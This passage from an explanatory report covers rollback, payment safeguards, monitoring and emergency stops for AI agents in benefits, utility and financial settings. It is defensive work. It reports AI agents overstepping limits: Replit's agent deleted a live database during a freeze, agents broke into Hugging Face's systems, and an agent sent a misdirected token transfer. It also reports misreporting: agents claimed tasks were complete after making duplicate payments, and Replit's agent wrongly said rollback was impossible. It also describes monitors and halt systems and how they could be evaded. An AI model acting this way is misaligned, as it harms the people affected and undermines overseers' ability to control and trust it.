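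STRATUS gives the clearest evidence that undoing helps. With GPT-4o, the full system solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt, so retrying alone helped little. The full system took about 14 minutes on average, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. It also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, but often because restarting the affected component made the artificial fault disappear.

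RAC logs every tool call. After a failure it retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally runs compensating actions in reverse order. In the hardest rollback test, an agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. Ordinary agents never succeeded, even with written instructions on recovery. With the more capable GPT-5.4, every design failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the designs firmly, but using a better model did not solve the problem.

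The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to work and had to modify it. They also found that their version could get stuck making new plans. In a scheduling task with permanently broken machines and no time limit, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. If an agency's agent did that with payments, tenants could receive thousands of mistaken demands for money.

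If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is dangerous. A payment tool with no registered refund would then look as harmless as one that reads a file. An agency should follow STRATUS and refuse the action, or refer it to a person.

POLAR gives each step of a proposed undo sequence a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a compensation loses points for whatever it can't recover, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any action whose undo sequence scores below 0.8. If the specialist judged that recovering a payment typically loses 30% of its value, payments would score at most 0.7 and POLAR would block them all.

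In tests, this strictness lowered some models' task scores. Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks, and average scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The scores measure task completion, so they don't show whether the blocked actions would have hurt anyone. Kang and colleagues also propose the undo sequence but don't test whether it would work.

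The benefits agency's agent takes only a few kinds of action, so its engineers can write and test every compensation themselves. A language model may be the only practical way to write compensations for a general office assistant, but a person should review them before the assistant starts work.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Suppose the agency's agent saves its state at 10:00, pays a tenant at 10:01 and crashes at 10:02. The harness restores the 10:00 state, in which the payment is still on the to-do list, and the agent pays again. Wang and colleagues point out that current frameworks for saving and restoring agents allow this.

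A lost reply can have the same effect without a crash. The bank makes the payment but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models on 12 workflows, running each workflow with and without the fault. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Software that simply resent the request caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials.

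An obvious precaution is an effect log, in which the agent's software records each action before sending it and the result afterwards. In these tests, a local log raised recovery only from 42.8% to 43.9%. After a lost reply, the log contains a request with no result, which shows that the outcome is uncertain but not whether the bank paid, so the software still has to check with the bank. In a smaller test on four workflows with newer commercial models, checking the service before retrying raised recovery from 43% to 75%.

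An AI system can duplicate an action, such as a payment, even if it checks whether the first request succeeded before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated tasks with nine recent models. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and caused duplicates in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they caused duplicates in 56% of cases, because they checked, found no payment and sent another request before the original arrived.

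Li proves that an agent cannot rule out duplicate payments just by checking whether the first request went through, unless it knows the longest possible delay. The agent cannot tell a lost request from a delayed one. To ensure that the payment is made even if the request is lost, it must eventually send another. If the original was only delayed and arrives after the second request is sent, the payment is made twice. In tests with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still allowed duplicates in 16% of cases.

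The remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to each request. The receiving service carries out a request with a given key only once and returns the original result for any repeat. When every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In Sah and colleagues' main tests, keys helped much less because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that accepted them. In a later test with commercial models, recovery rose from 33% to 97% when all 12 workflows used such a service.

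An idempotency key doesn't prevent a duplicate if the retry carries a different key. Conventional software resends an identical request, but a language model writes the request again and may word it differently. If the harness calculates the key from the text, changing the payment reference from "April rent" to "Rent for April" produces a new key, and the bank pays twice. In Li's tests of delayed requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, none of which caused a duplicate. Agents made up a new key in two cases, for instance by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Most of the other duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key.

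The benefits agency should therefore have the payer, which contains no model, build the key from facts that don't depend on wording, such as the claim number and the month. If the agent proposes April's rent for the same claim again, the payer will find that the key has already been used. If the amount has changed, the payer should refuse the payment and alert a caseworker, because the proposal might be an error or a legitimate top-up. The agency must store the list of used keys outside anything it restores with the agent, or the restore will also remove the protection against duplicate payments.

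Keys do not repair a step that stopped halfway. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step changes partway through, and neither keys, nor a local log, nor simple retries recovered any of them. Checking the service's state before acting recovered one. The saga is also weak here, because its algorithm has no compensation for a step that only partly failed.

The agent's own report will rarely reveal a duplicate. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had caused one. The agency has to find duplicates by comparing its payments with the bank's statement.

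### Backups the agent cannot reach

If an agent deletes or corrupts the records themselves, a list of undo steps cannot restore them, so the benefits agency needs a separate copy. PocketOS's working backups were in the volume that its agent deleted. The agency should keep backups under a different account, with a credential that neither the agent nor its harness holds. The backup service should pull copies from the database, so that the agent's side never needs permission to write to the backup store. A fixed retention period, during which even an administrator cannot delete a copy, also protects the backups if someone steals an administrator's password.

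In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service builds and hosts programs. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

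Replit's rollback worked, but its user nearly didn't try it because the agent had told him it wouldn't work. The people responsible for a system need to know what they can restore, and how, before something goes wrong. They can learn this from a restore drill. Once a month, the benefits agency could load its latest backup onto separate machines, check that every claim is there, compare the payment totals with the bank's statement and time the whole process. The agency might find that the backup omits the uploaded letters, or that a restore it expected to take two hours takes two days.

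Backups also lose recent work. If the agency copies its database at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes it at 4 p.m., the restored version lacks 14 hours of changes, including the records of payments made in that time. The payer could then make those payments again, so the agency has to add them from the bank's records before restarting it. If the agent has been corrupting records for six weeks and the agency keeps backups for only 30 days, every copy contains some of the damage. The agency therefore needs to keep some copies for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed.

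### Checks before irreversible actions

In August 2026, Australia's signals agency, ASD, described a gym-booking case in which an AI assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. A backup would not have fully repaired the harm. Even if the assistant could have restored the name, somebody else might have taken the place in the meantime, and the gym would have had to choose which customer to disappoint. The user could have accepted a risk to their own booking but had no right to accept one for another customer. ASD recommends that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly where other users or outside services may be involved.

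As a general rule, if nobody can reverse an action afterwards, someone or something independent of the agent must check it first. For payments, the agency can estimate when a person's check is worth its cost. Suppose 0.5% of proposed payments are wrong, a caseworker catches 60% of those, and a five-minute check costs £2. If the agency would normally recover 80% of a wrong £200 payment, checking a payment of that size saves an average of 12p, which is less than the check costs. Checking a £2,000 payment that the agency could not recover at all saves an average of £6.

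The calculation does not suit harms without a price, such as the loss of a home. The agency should therefore have a person check a refusal that could lead to eviction, however small the sum.

Such a check should look for evidence against the action, not just confirm that the agent's reasons sound plausible. Wang and colleagues judged that in 74% of the failed runs, an independent reviewer reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error, though they did not test this. The caseworker checking a refusal should see the payslip and the landlord's letter before reading the agent's conclusion.

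Making an action reversible often takes less work than checking it every time. The agency can move files to a store that it empties after 30 days, and hold outgoing letters for an hour so that staff can withdraw them. People then need to check only the actions that the agency cannot delay or undo, and can spend longer on each.

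## Stopping safely and keeping essential services running

Holds, backups and refunds limit the damage from a faulty agent only if somebody also stops the agent. But the benefits agency's agent also pays the rent of thousands of people whose claims it has handled correctly, and they will suffer if the agency switches it off without a replacement. The agency has to decide beforehand how much of the agent's work to stop and what will do that work in the meantime.

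### Six responses to a fault

Suppose a water company in the same town uses an AI model to set the speed of the pumps that fill its water tower. The model saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap. When something goes wrong, both organisations have the same range of responses:

| Response | Benefits agency | Water company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | the payer refuses a payment | the pump controller ignores an impossible speed | the AI may try another way |
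| Withdraw authority | caseworkers approve every proposal | the model suggests speeds and an operator sets them | staff need time for the extra work |
| Hold the last safe state | tenants get the last amount that staff verified | the pumps stay at their present speed | circumstances change |
| Switch to a simpler controller | fixed rules decide the easy claims | the pumps run whenever the tower is low | it costs more or covers fewer cases |
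| Go manual | caseworkers decide claims | operators run the pumps by hand | staff may be too few or out of practice |
| Stop | no payments leave | the pumps stop | everyone loses the service |

The narrowest response that is sure to contain the fault usually does the least harm. If one forged letter has deceived the agent, the agency can block that claim and keep processing the others. If the agent keeps looking for another way to make the payment, blocking the claim is not enough, so the payer could automatically withdraw the agent's authority after three refusals in an hour.

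If nobody knows the cause yet, it is safer to start with a broad response and narrow it later. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting.

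### When stopping is itself the hazard

A railway signal can turn red when it fails because a stationary train is usually safe. The benefits agency can also pause payments safely for a while. If rent is due on Friday, delaying a payment from Monday to Tuesday harms nobody, but delaying it until Friday evening harms the person who needed it for rent.

Power grid operators have to match generation to consumption from one second to the next. If a large power station suddenly stops, the grid's frequency falls, other generators may disconnect to avoid damage, and the failure can spread across a region. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel goes on producing heat, so the cooling system has to keep working long afterwards.

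If a town's water pumps stop, the water tower can supply the town for a few hours. After that the pressure falls, and dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks in the pipes. Stopping every pump at once can also send a pressure surge through the network and burst a main. The equipment that adds chlorine should stop if it adds too much, but then the water company also has to close the outlet, or untreated water will reach people's homes.

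The company should therefore work out, for each process, what would happen if the AI stopped at the worst possible moment and how soon someone would be harmed. *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), contrasts a bank, where an AI failure might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where an AI failure in the control system might cut off power or water. The contrast understates the risk at banks whose agents can make payments, but it explains why a utility needs more than a way to switch the AI off.

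### Whether a halt comes in time

A halt prevents a harm only if

t_d + t_s < t_h

where t_d is the time it takes to detect the problem and decide to stop, t_s is the time from that decision until the system actually stops, and t_h is the time from the first bad action until the harm is beyond repair. An agent that takes r actions a second will meanwhile take r × (t_d + t_s) of them.

At ten actions a second, a halt that takes 35 seconds lets 350 actions through, even if detection is instant. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in about nine seconds, so even a 35-second halt ordered at the start would have finished about 26 seconds too late. Only a gate or a delay can prevent harm that quick. The hosting company now waits 48 hours before deletion, which increases t_h.

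The benefits agency has more time. At 500 wrong payments an hour, a 35-second halt lets through about five, worth £1,000. The time taken to detect and assess a problem matters much more. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If the agency took that long, it could make 500 wrong payments, worth £100,000, before anyone ordered a halt. Halving that hour would prevent 250 of them, compared with two or three from halving the 35 seconds. If the agency also held every payment for two hours, staff could still cancel all the wrong ones.

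Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The US-Canadian inquiry into the blackout of 14 August 2003 found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. The company's operators didn't know, and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. About two hours later, some 50 million people lost power. A monitor should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, and the system it protects should treat a missing signal as a fault.

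### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for halting models during research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes monitoring models that inspect the reasoning and actions of a model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves without waiting for a person. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

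The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a store of recent permission checks that saves the software from repeating them. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of remembered permissions in 1975 because a job can continue on an old approval until the stored copy expires. OpenAI is working towards an immediate halt. The benefits agency's payer handles few enough payments that it can check the agent's permission for each one.

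If Control Room fails, is switched off or is tampered with, the model software refuses all requests from protected jobs until service returns. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all frontier-model research and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. An agent therefore cannot free itself by disabling Control Room, although it could cause an outage. Refusing all requests suits research, where pausing an experiment rarely endangers anyone. The water company would need to add a fallback mode to this design, because a fault in the central system would otherwise leave the pumps without instructions.

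OpenAI's customer services have separate arrangements for emergencies and for taking a model offline. A benefits agency that buys access to a model therefore needs a stop mechanism that it controls.

Halting a model's output also doesn't stop what the model has already started. If an agent has launched a program that deletes files, the program can keep running after the model stops. A complete stop has to end any programs the agent has launched, cancel any jobs it has scheduled and revoke its credentials.

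Some events justify an automatic stop without judging the model's intentions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. No legitimate training job should do that, so little discussion is needed before stopping one that does.

Other warning signs are harder to interpret, and companies increasingly leave that to AI. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. US agencies warned the same month against relying on AI alone for this. If a monitor shares the agent's blind spots,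 t_d will be very long, however fast the halt is.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

The water company still needs something to run the pumps after it halts the model. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described an architecture for this called Simplex. A capable controller, too complex for engineers to verify, runs the system most of the time. Its backup is a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can show keeps the system safe. A switch monitors the system and transfers control to the backup before the capable controller can do serious damage. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

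The difficulty is knowing when to switch. The simple controller can rescue the system from some states but not from others, and engineers call the states it can handle the recovery region, R. One way to define R uses a function V(x), which measures how far the system's state x is from a safe resting point:

R = {x : V(x) ≤ 1}

Engineers choose V so that the simple controller always reduces its value and every state in R is within the physical limits. If the simple controller takes over while the system is in R, the system stays there. The switch therefore has to act early enough that the system is still in R when the takeover is complete.

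For a water tower, ordinary arithmetic is enough. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 200 square metres and the water must stay between 1 and 5 metres deep. The town uses at most 300 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps can supply 400. If the model wrongly stops the pumps at peak demand, the level falls by 1.5 metres an hour. The switch checks the level every five minutes and the pumps take ten minutes to reach full speed, so the level could keep falling for a quarter of an hour:

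switching level = 1 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.375 metres

At or below that level, the simple controller takes over and runs the pumps at full speed. In the worst case, the water falls to 1 metre, then rises by half a metre an hour even at peak demand. A switch set at 1.1 metres would act too late, because the water could fall to about 0.7 metres first.

A similar calculation gives the upper limit. If nobody is using water, full pumping raises the level by 2 metres an hour. With five minutes between checks and one minute to slow the pumps safely, the switch must act at 4.8 metres. Between the two limits, the model can set the pump speeds that save the most money. The switch should also take over if the model stops sending instructions or sends ones that make no sense.

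This protection depends on the figures being right. If a main bursts and the town loses 500 cubic metres an hour, even full pumping can't keep up, and the company has to close valves and send out a repair crew. The model can also do damage without breaking either limit. It might wear out the pumps by starting and stopping them dozens of times an hour while keeping the water level normal, so the company also needs to limit pump starts.

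A faulty sensor would be worse, because a level gauge stuck at 3 metres gives the model, the switch and the simple controller the same wrong reading, which is another common-cause failure. The company therefore needs a separate safety system, such as a float that rises with the water and cuts the pumps' power when the level is just below the brim. A second float near the bottom can start a reserve pump. The floats have their own wiring and no network connection, so the AI cannot alter them. The AI should also have no access to the switching levels or the simple controller's program, even if changing them would save electricity.

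The benefits agency can build something similar for routine payments. If the agent fails, a short program could pay continuing claimants what they last received before the faulty version was released. Suppose this covers 47,000 of the 50,000 claims, and caseworkers decide the other 3,000, which are new or have changed. The program would overpay some people whose wages had risen, but claimants could still pay their rent.

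However, no equation defines the recovery region for a fair decision. The agency would have to base its switch on indirect signs, such as the error rate in a daily sample of payments or the agent suddenly refusing far more claims than usual.

### The guidance on operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance recommends much of what Simplex provides, though it does not mention Simplex. It recommends that operators be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and that they set performance and safety thresholds below which they stop using the AI. It gives no figures, which makes sense because a safe threshold for a water tower would not apply to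 a power station.

Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They expect such models mainly in a company's business systems, perhaps working on data from the plant, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. They prefer the plant to send data out without giving the AI a standing connection back in. The water company's model has to send pump speeds in, so it carries more risk than one that only forecasts when a pump will need repair. A connection that accepts only one number and rejects any speed outside a fixed range would reduce that risk.

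The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of machinery unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. A person has time to approve a pumping plan for the night ahead, but not a correction that a power grid needs within a second. For fast processes, people have to set the limits in advance and let a simple machine enforce them.

AI also creates new ways for a plant to fail, so CISA and its partners advise operators to cover these failures in their safety and emergency procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. They advise operators buying equipment to ask whether it works without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to agree conditions under which they can switch off its AI features. The advice is voluntary, and some equipment already on the market needs an internet connection for its AI to work.

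### Restarting after a stop

In October 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, and two other US bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do not act as intended or authorised. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that use them. NIST uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as the OCC does.

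The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's rules or controls, such as unauthorised payments or movements of physical equipment. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them. That distinction is useful to researchers who study how models misbehave, but the benefits agency shouldn't build it into its stop procedure, because when an unexplained payment goes out, staff won't know whether a forged letter or the model itself caused it.

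The three bodies recommend a written policy that lists likely situations and the response to each, with software that enforces the policy automatically. They also recommend regular drills and ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. Johnson reports that they want "shut down policies" for deciding when to take a model or test offline, and want executives to be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executives should decide only after they have learned the risks.

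Involving executives makes more sense for a restart than for an emergency stop, because reaching an executive at midnight adds to t_d. A restart is rarely as urgent if the fallback mode works, so it can wait for someone senior who did not build the agent and has read the evidence.

The practices place evidence collection and shutdown in one stage of the response, and require organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. At the benefits agency, staff would fix the prompt that caused the overpayments, confirm that the stop was complete, and look through the agent's saved notes. They would also recheck any proposals still in the queue, because the payer might otherwise send them as soon as it restarts. They would then repeat the incident on the test copy to confirm that the fix works, and check that the test copy still can't reach the bank.

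NIST and its partners also advise designers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A restart test should therefore include a capable model trying to escape by a different route, in an environment where it can do no harm. If the model fails to escape, the agent could return to service handling only 1% of claims at first.

Nobody has fully settled who should do what when an AI incident involves several organisations. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. The benefits agency can stop its payments but can't examine the model's internals, while the provider can withdraw the model but can't tell which tenants were overpaid. The two should agree beforehand whom to call and what records each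 will keep.

### Keeping people able to take over

A manual fallback is of little use if the staff no longer know how to do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of automated systems lose routine practice, yet must take over when conditions are most difficult. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

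Staff who keep their manual skills can restore a service quickly after an attack. In December 2015, attackers took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours, largely by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. A more automated company with fewer crews might have taken much longer.

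CISA and its partners warn about this loss of manual skill and recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. The water company could run its pumps by hand for one shift a month. It would pay a little more for electricity, but new operators would learn how the tower behaves.

Even well-practised staff may be too few to do the work. If the simple program can't handle 3,000 benefits claims and each takes 20 minutes, the backlog is 1,000 hours of work. Four caseworkers on 35-hour weeks would need just over seven weeks to clear it, and clearing it within one week would take 29 caseworkers. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to replace human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in time or reverse course. If the agency bought the agent to save on staff, it should count the cost of a reserve,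 such as trained staff in other departments, against that saving.

### Several services on one provider

Suppose the water company, the benefits agency and the local hospital all use a model from the same provider. An outage at that provider would put all three into fallback mode on the same day, and their fallback plans may depend on the same contractors and temporary staff. Each plan could work when drilled separately but fail when all three organisations need those workers at once.

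This kind of concentration is a particular concern in the Carnegie study. Pendleton and colleagues had already warned in 2024 about dependence on a handful of cloud companies, which several large outages have since shown to be dangerous, and they now see AI investment concentrated in a few companies too. Essential services and AI also depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A power company's procedure for restarting the grid has to work without an AI model, because the model's data centre might have no power until the grid is restored.

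A second provider would help with a simple outage, but the agency would have to test the second model as carefully as the first. The second provider might also lack capacity, because many of the failed provider's other customers would probably switch to it at the same time. The simple pump controller avoids this problem because it can run on a small computer at the waterworks.

Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to build in resilience now, because changes will become difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is part of the infrastructure. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyberattacks ever since. The warning about AI is a forecast, but it fits the problem of manual capacity, since an agency can keep four experienced caseworkers much more easily than it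 can replace them ten years after they leave.

### False alarms and a stop that people trust

Suppose the benefits agency has two real episodes of overpayment a year, and its monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of hours. That is about 88 false alarms a year, so even if the monitor catches both real episodes, only about one alarm in 45 is genuine. If every alarm stops all payments, staff will soon ignore the alarms or find a way to disable the stop. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes. They advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

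The agency can limit the disruption from each false alarm by making its first response small. After a weak warning, it might delay only the suspicious payments for an hour, then withdraw the agent's authority if there were a second, independent sign of trouble. OpenAI filters its alarms similarly. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity with every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. In August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

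OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts is also sensible because it doesn't require staff to prove that something is wrong before they pause the work. This will cause some unnecessary pauses, which people will tolerate only if restarting is quick and nobody is punished for a reasonable mistake.

Staff will sometimes have a good reason to bypass a stop, for instance when a broken monitor keeps halting payments. The agency should require approval from two people, record each bypass and set it to expire automatically after a few hours. Otherwise a temporary bypass could leave the agent without a working stop for months.

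The agency could test these measures in drills by planting a series of harmless wrong payments without warning the team on duty, then timing how long the team takes to notice them, stop the agent and start the fallback program. If the engineer needs 50 minutes to find someone who knows the procedure, shortening the technical halt from 35 seconds to one second will barely reduce the total response time.

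## Limits, holds and reversals where AI handles money

Fifty minutes is a long time for a system that handles money, because an instant bank transfer takes seconds and an agent can make hundreds before anyone reacts. By then the recipients may have spent the money or moved it abroad. The benefits agency can restore a deleted database from its own backup, but it needs help from the recipient, a bank or a court to recover a mistaken payment.

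### When a payment becomes final

Settlement finality is the point after which a payment is unconditional and neither the payer nor the payment system can revoke it. Both the timing and the remaining remedies depend on the kind of payment:

| Payment | When it binds the payer | How the payer might get the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Card | the bank approves it in seconds and the merchant receives the money later | a chargeback, often available for about 120 days, if the customer has valid grounds |
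| Instant bank transfer | within seconds | the recipient agrees or a court orders it, though some fraud victims get compensation |
| Share trade | as soon as the exchange matches the two orders | the exchange cancels a clearly erroneous trade, or the firm trades back at the current price |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | once the network confirms it, usually within seconds or minutes | the recipient sends it back, though issuers of some tokens can freeze them |

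A delay between trade and settlement does not necessarily give anyone time to withdraw. American shares settle one business day after the trade, but a firm that buys the wrong shares is committed to paying for them once the trade is made. It usually has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

Chargebacks work because card networks' rules let the customer's bank take money back through the merchant's bank. Nobody has that power over an ordinary bitcoin transfer. For bank transfers, British rules make banks compensate some fraud victims without reversing the payment. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the sending bank must usually reimburse a consumer whom a fraudster tricked into paying, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank covers half the cost. This would not help the benefits agency if its agent misread a payslip, because no fraudster would be involved.

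### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 is among the best-documented cases of software spending money faster than people could follow, though it involved no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

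Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

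In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The gradual installation did not work as a canary release, presumably because no order carried the flag until the programme opened.

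From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept trading after the customers' orders were complete.

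In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders still arrived with the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. The older software had been harmless only while nobody sent it that flag. So before reinstalling an earlier release, an engineer needs to know how it will handle current inputs. If there is no time to find out, disconnecting the system is safer, but Knight had no procedure telling staff when to do so.

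### Limits outside the trading system

Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which might have saved the company if it had been connected to the software that sent orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate to their final $6.65 billion, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

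The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure two years earlier. SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, to limit the financial exposure of brokers that trade directly on exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take a customer or the whole firm over a credit or capital limit
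- its price or size is outside set bounds
- it appears to duplicate another order

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

A limit on total exposure belongs at the last point before an order leaves the firm, where it can work regardless of whether a person, an old program or an AI model produced the order. Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface and its order management system, but the fault was in the router, which came after both.

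Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

US exchanges have their own safeguards. They pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% below its previous close, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A separate rule pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays outside a band around its recent average. These halts respond to prices, whatever the cause, and protect the market more than the firm making the error. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its effects on a broad index would largely have cancelled out. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more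 than 10%.

### How much a hold can save

A share trade cannot usually wait, but many payments can, and staff can cancel a payment while the payer holds it. Suppose the payer allows at most q pounds per payment and n payments an hour, and holds each one for h hours. Staff need T hours from the first wrong payment to stop the agent and cancel everything on hold. Then:

loss ≤ q × n × max(0, T − h)

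If each payment is held for h hours and staff take T hours to stop the agent, the agency can lose only the payments proposed in the first T − h hours. If staff stop the agent within h hours, no wrong payment goes out. With a cap of £500 per payment, 100 payments an hour, a four-hour hold and six hours to stop the agent, the agency can lose at most £500 × 100 × 2 = £100,000. Without the hold, it could lose £300,000.

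The payer has to enforce both q and n, because otherwise the agent could split one payment of £5,000 into ten of £500. The number per hour should also be a firm limit, not an average, because attempts can come in bursts. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest with $6,500 in prizes for people who could talk an AI bank agent into sending them money. The contest ran from March to August, but 4,272 of the 4,371 attempts came in the first week, about 25 an hour.

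A hold without monitoring only delays the loss. For the 61-hour weekend fault described earlier, the bound on the loss rises to £2.85 million, so the agency still needs its £500,000 limit on the running total.

### Two misdirected transfers in 2026

The formula is not very reassuring if one payment can empty the account. In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde transferred 52.439 million of its LOBSTAR tokens to a user. They were worth about $440,000 when ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the transfer. One observer suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and had misread a figure from an API by a factor of a thousand, which is plausible but not established.

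A cap measured in tokens might not have stopped this, since the agent could have misread the cap in the same way. The wallet, the software that holds the keys and signs transfers, should convert each payment into dollars using a price the agent cannot alter. It should also suspend the agent after an abnormal transfer. Lobstar Wilde was handing out tokens again within hours, including some worth $500 for tasks such as throwing a stone into a river.

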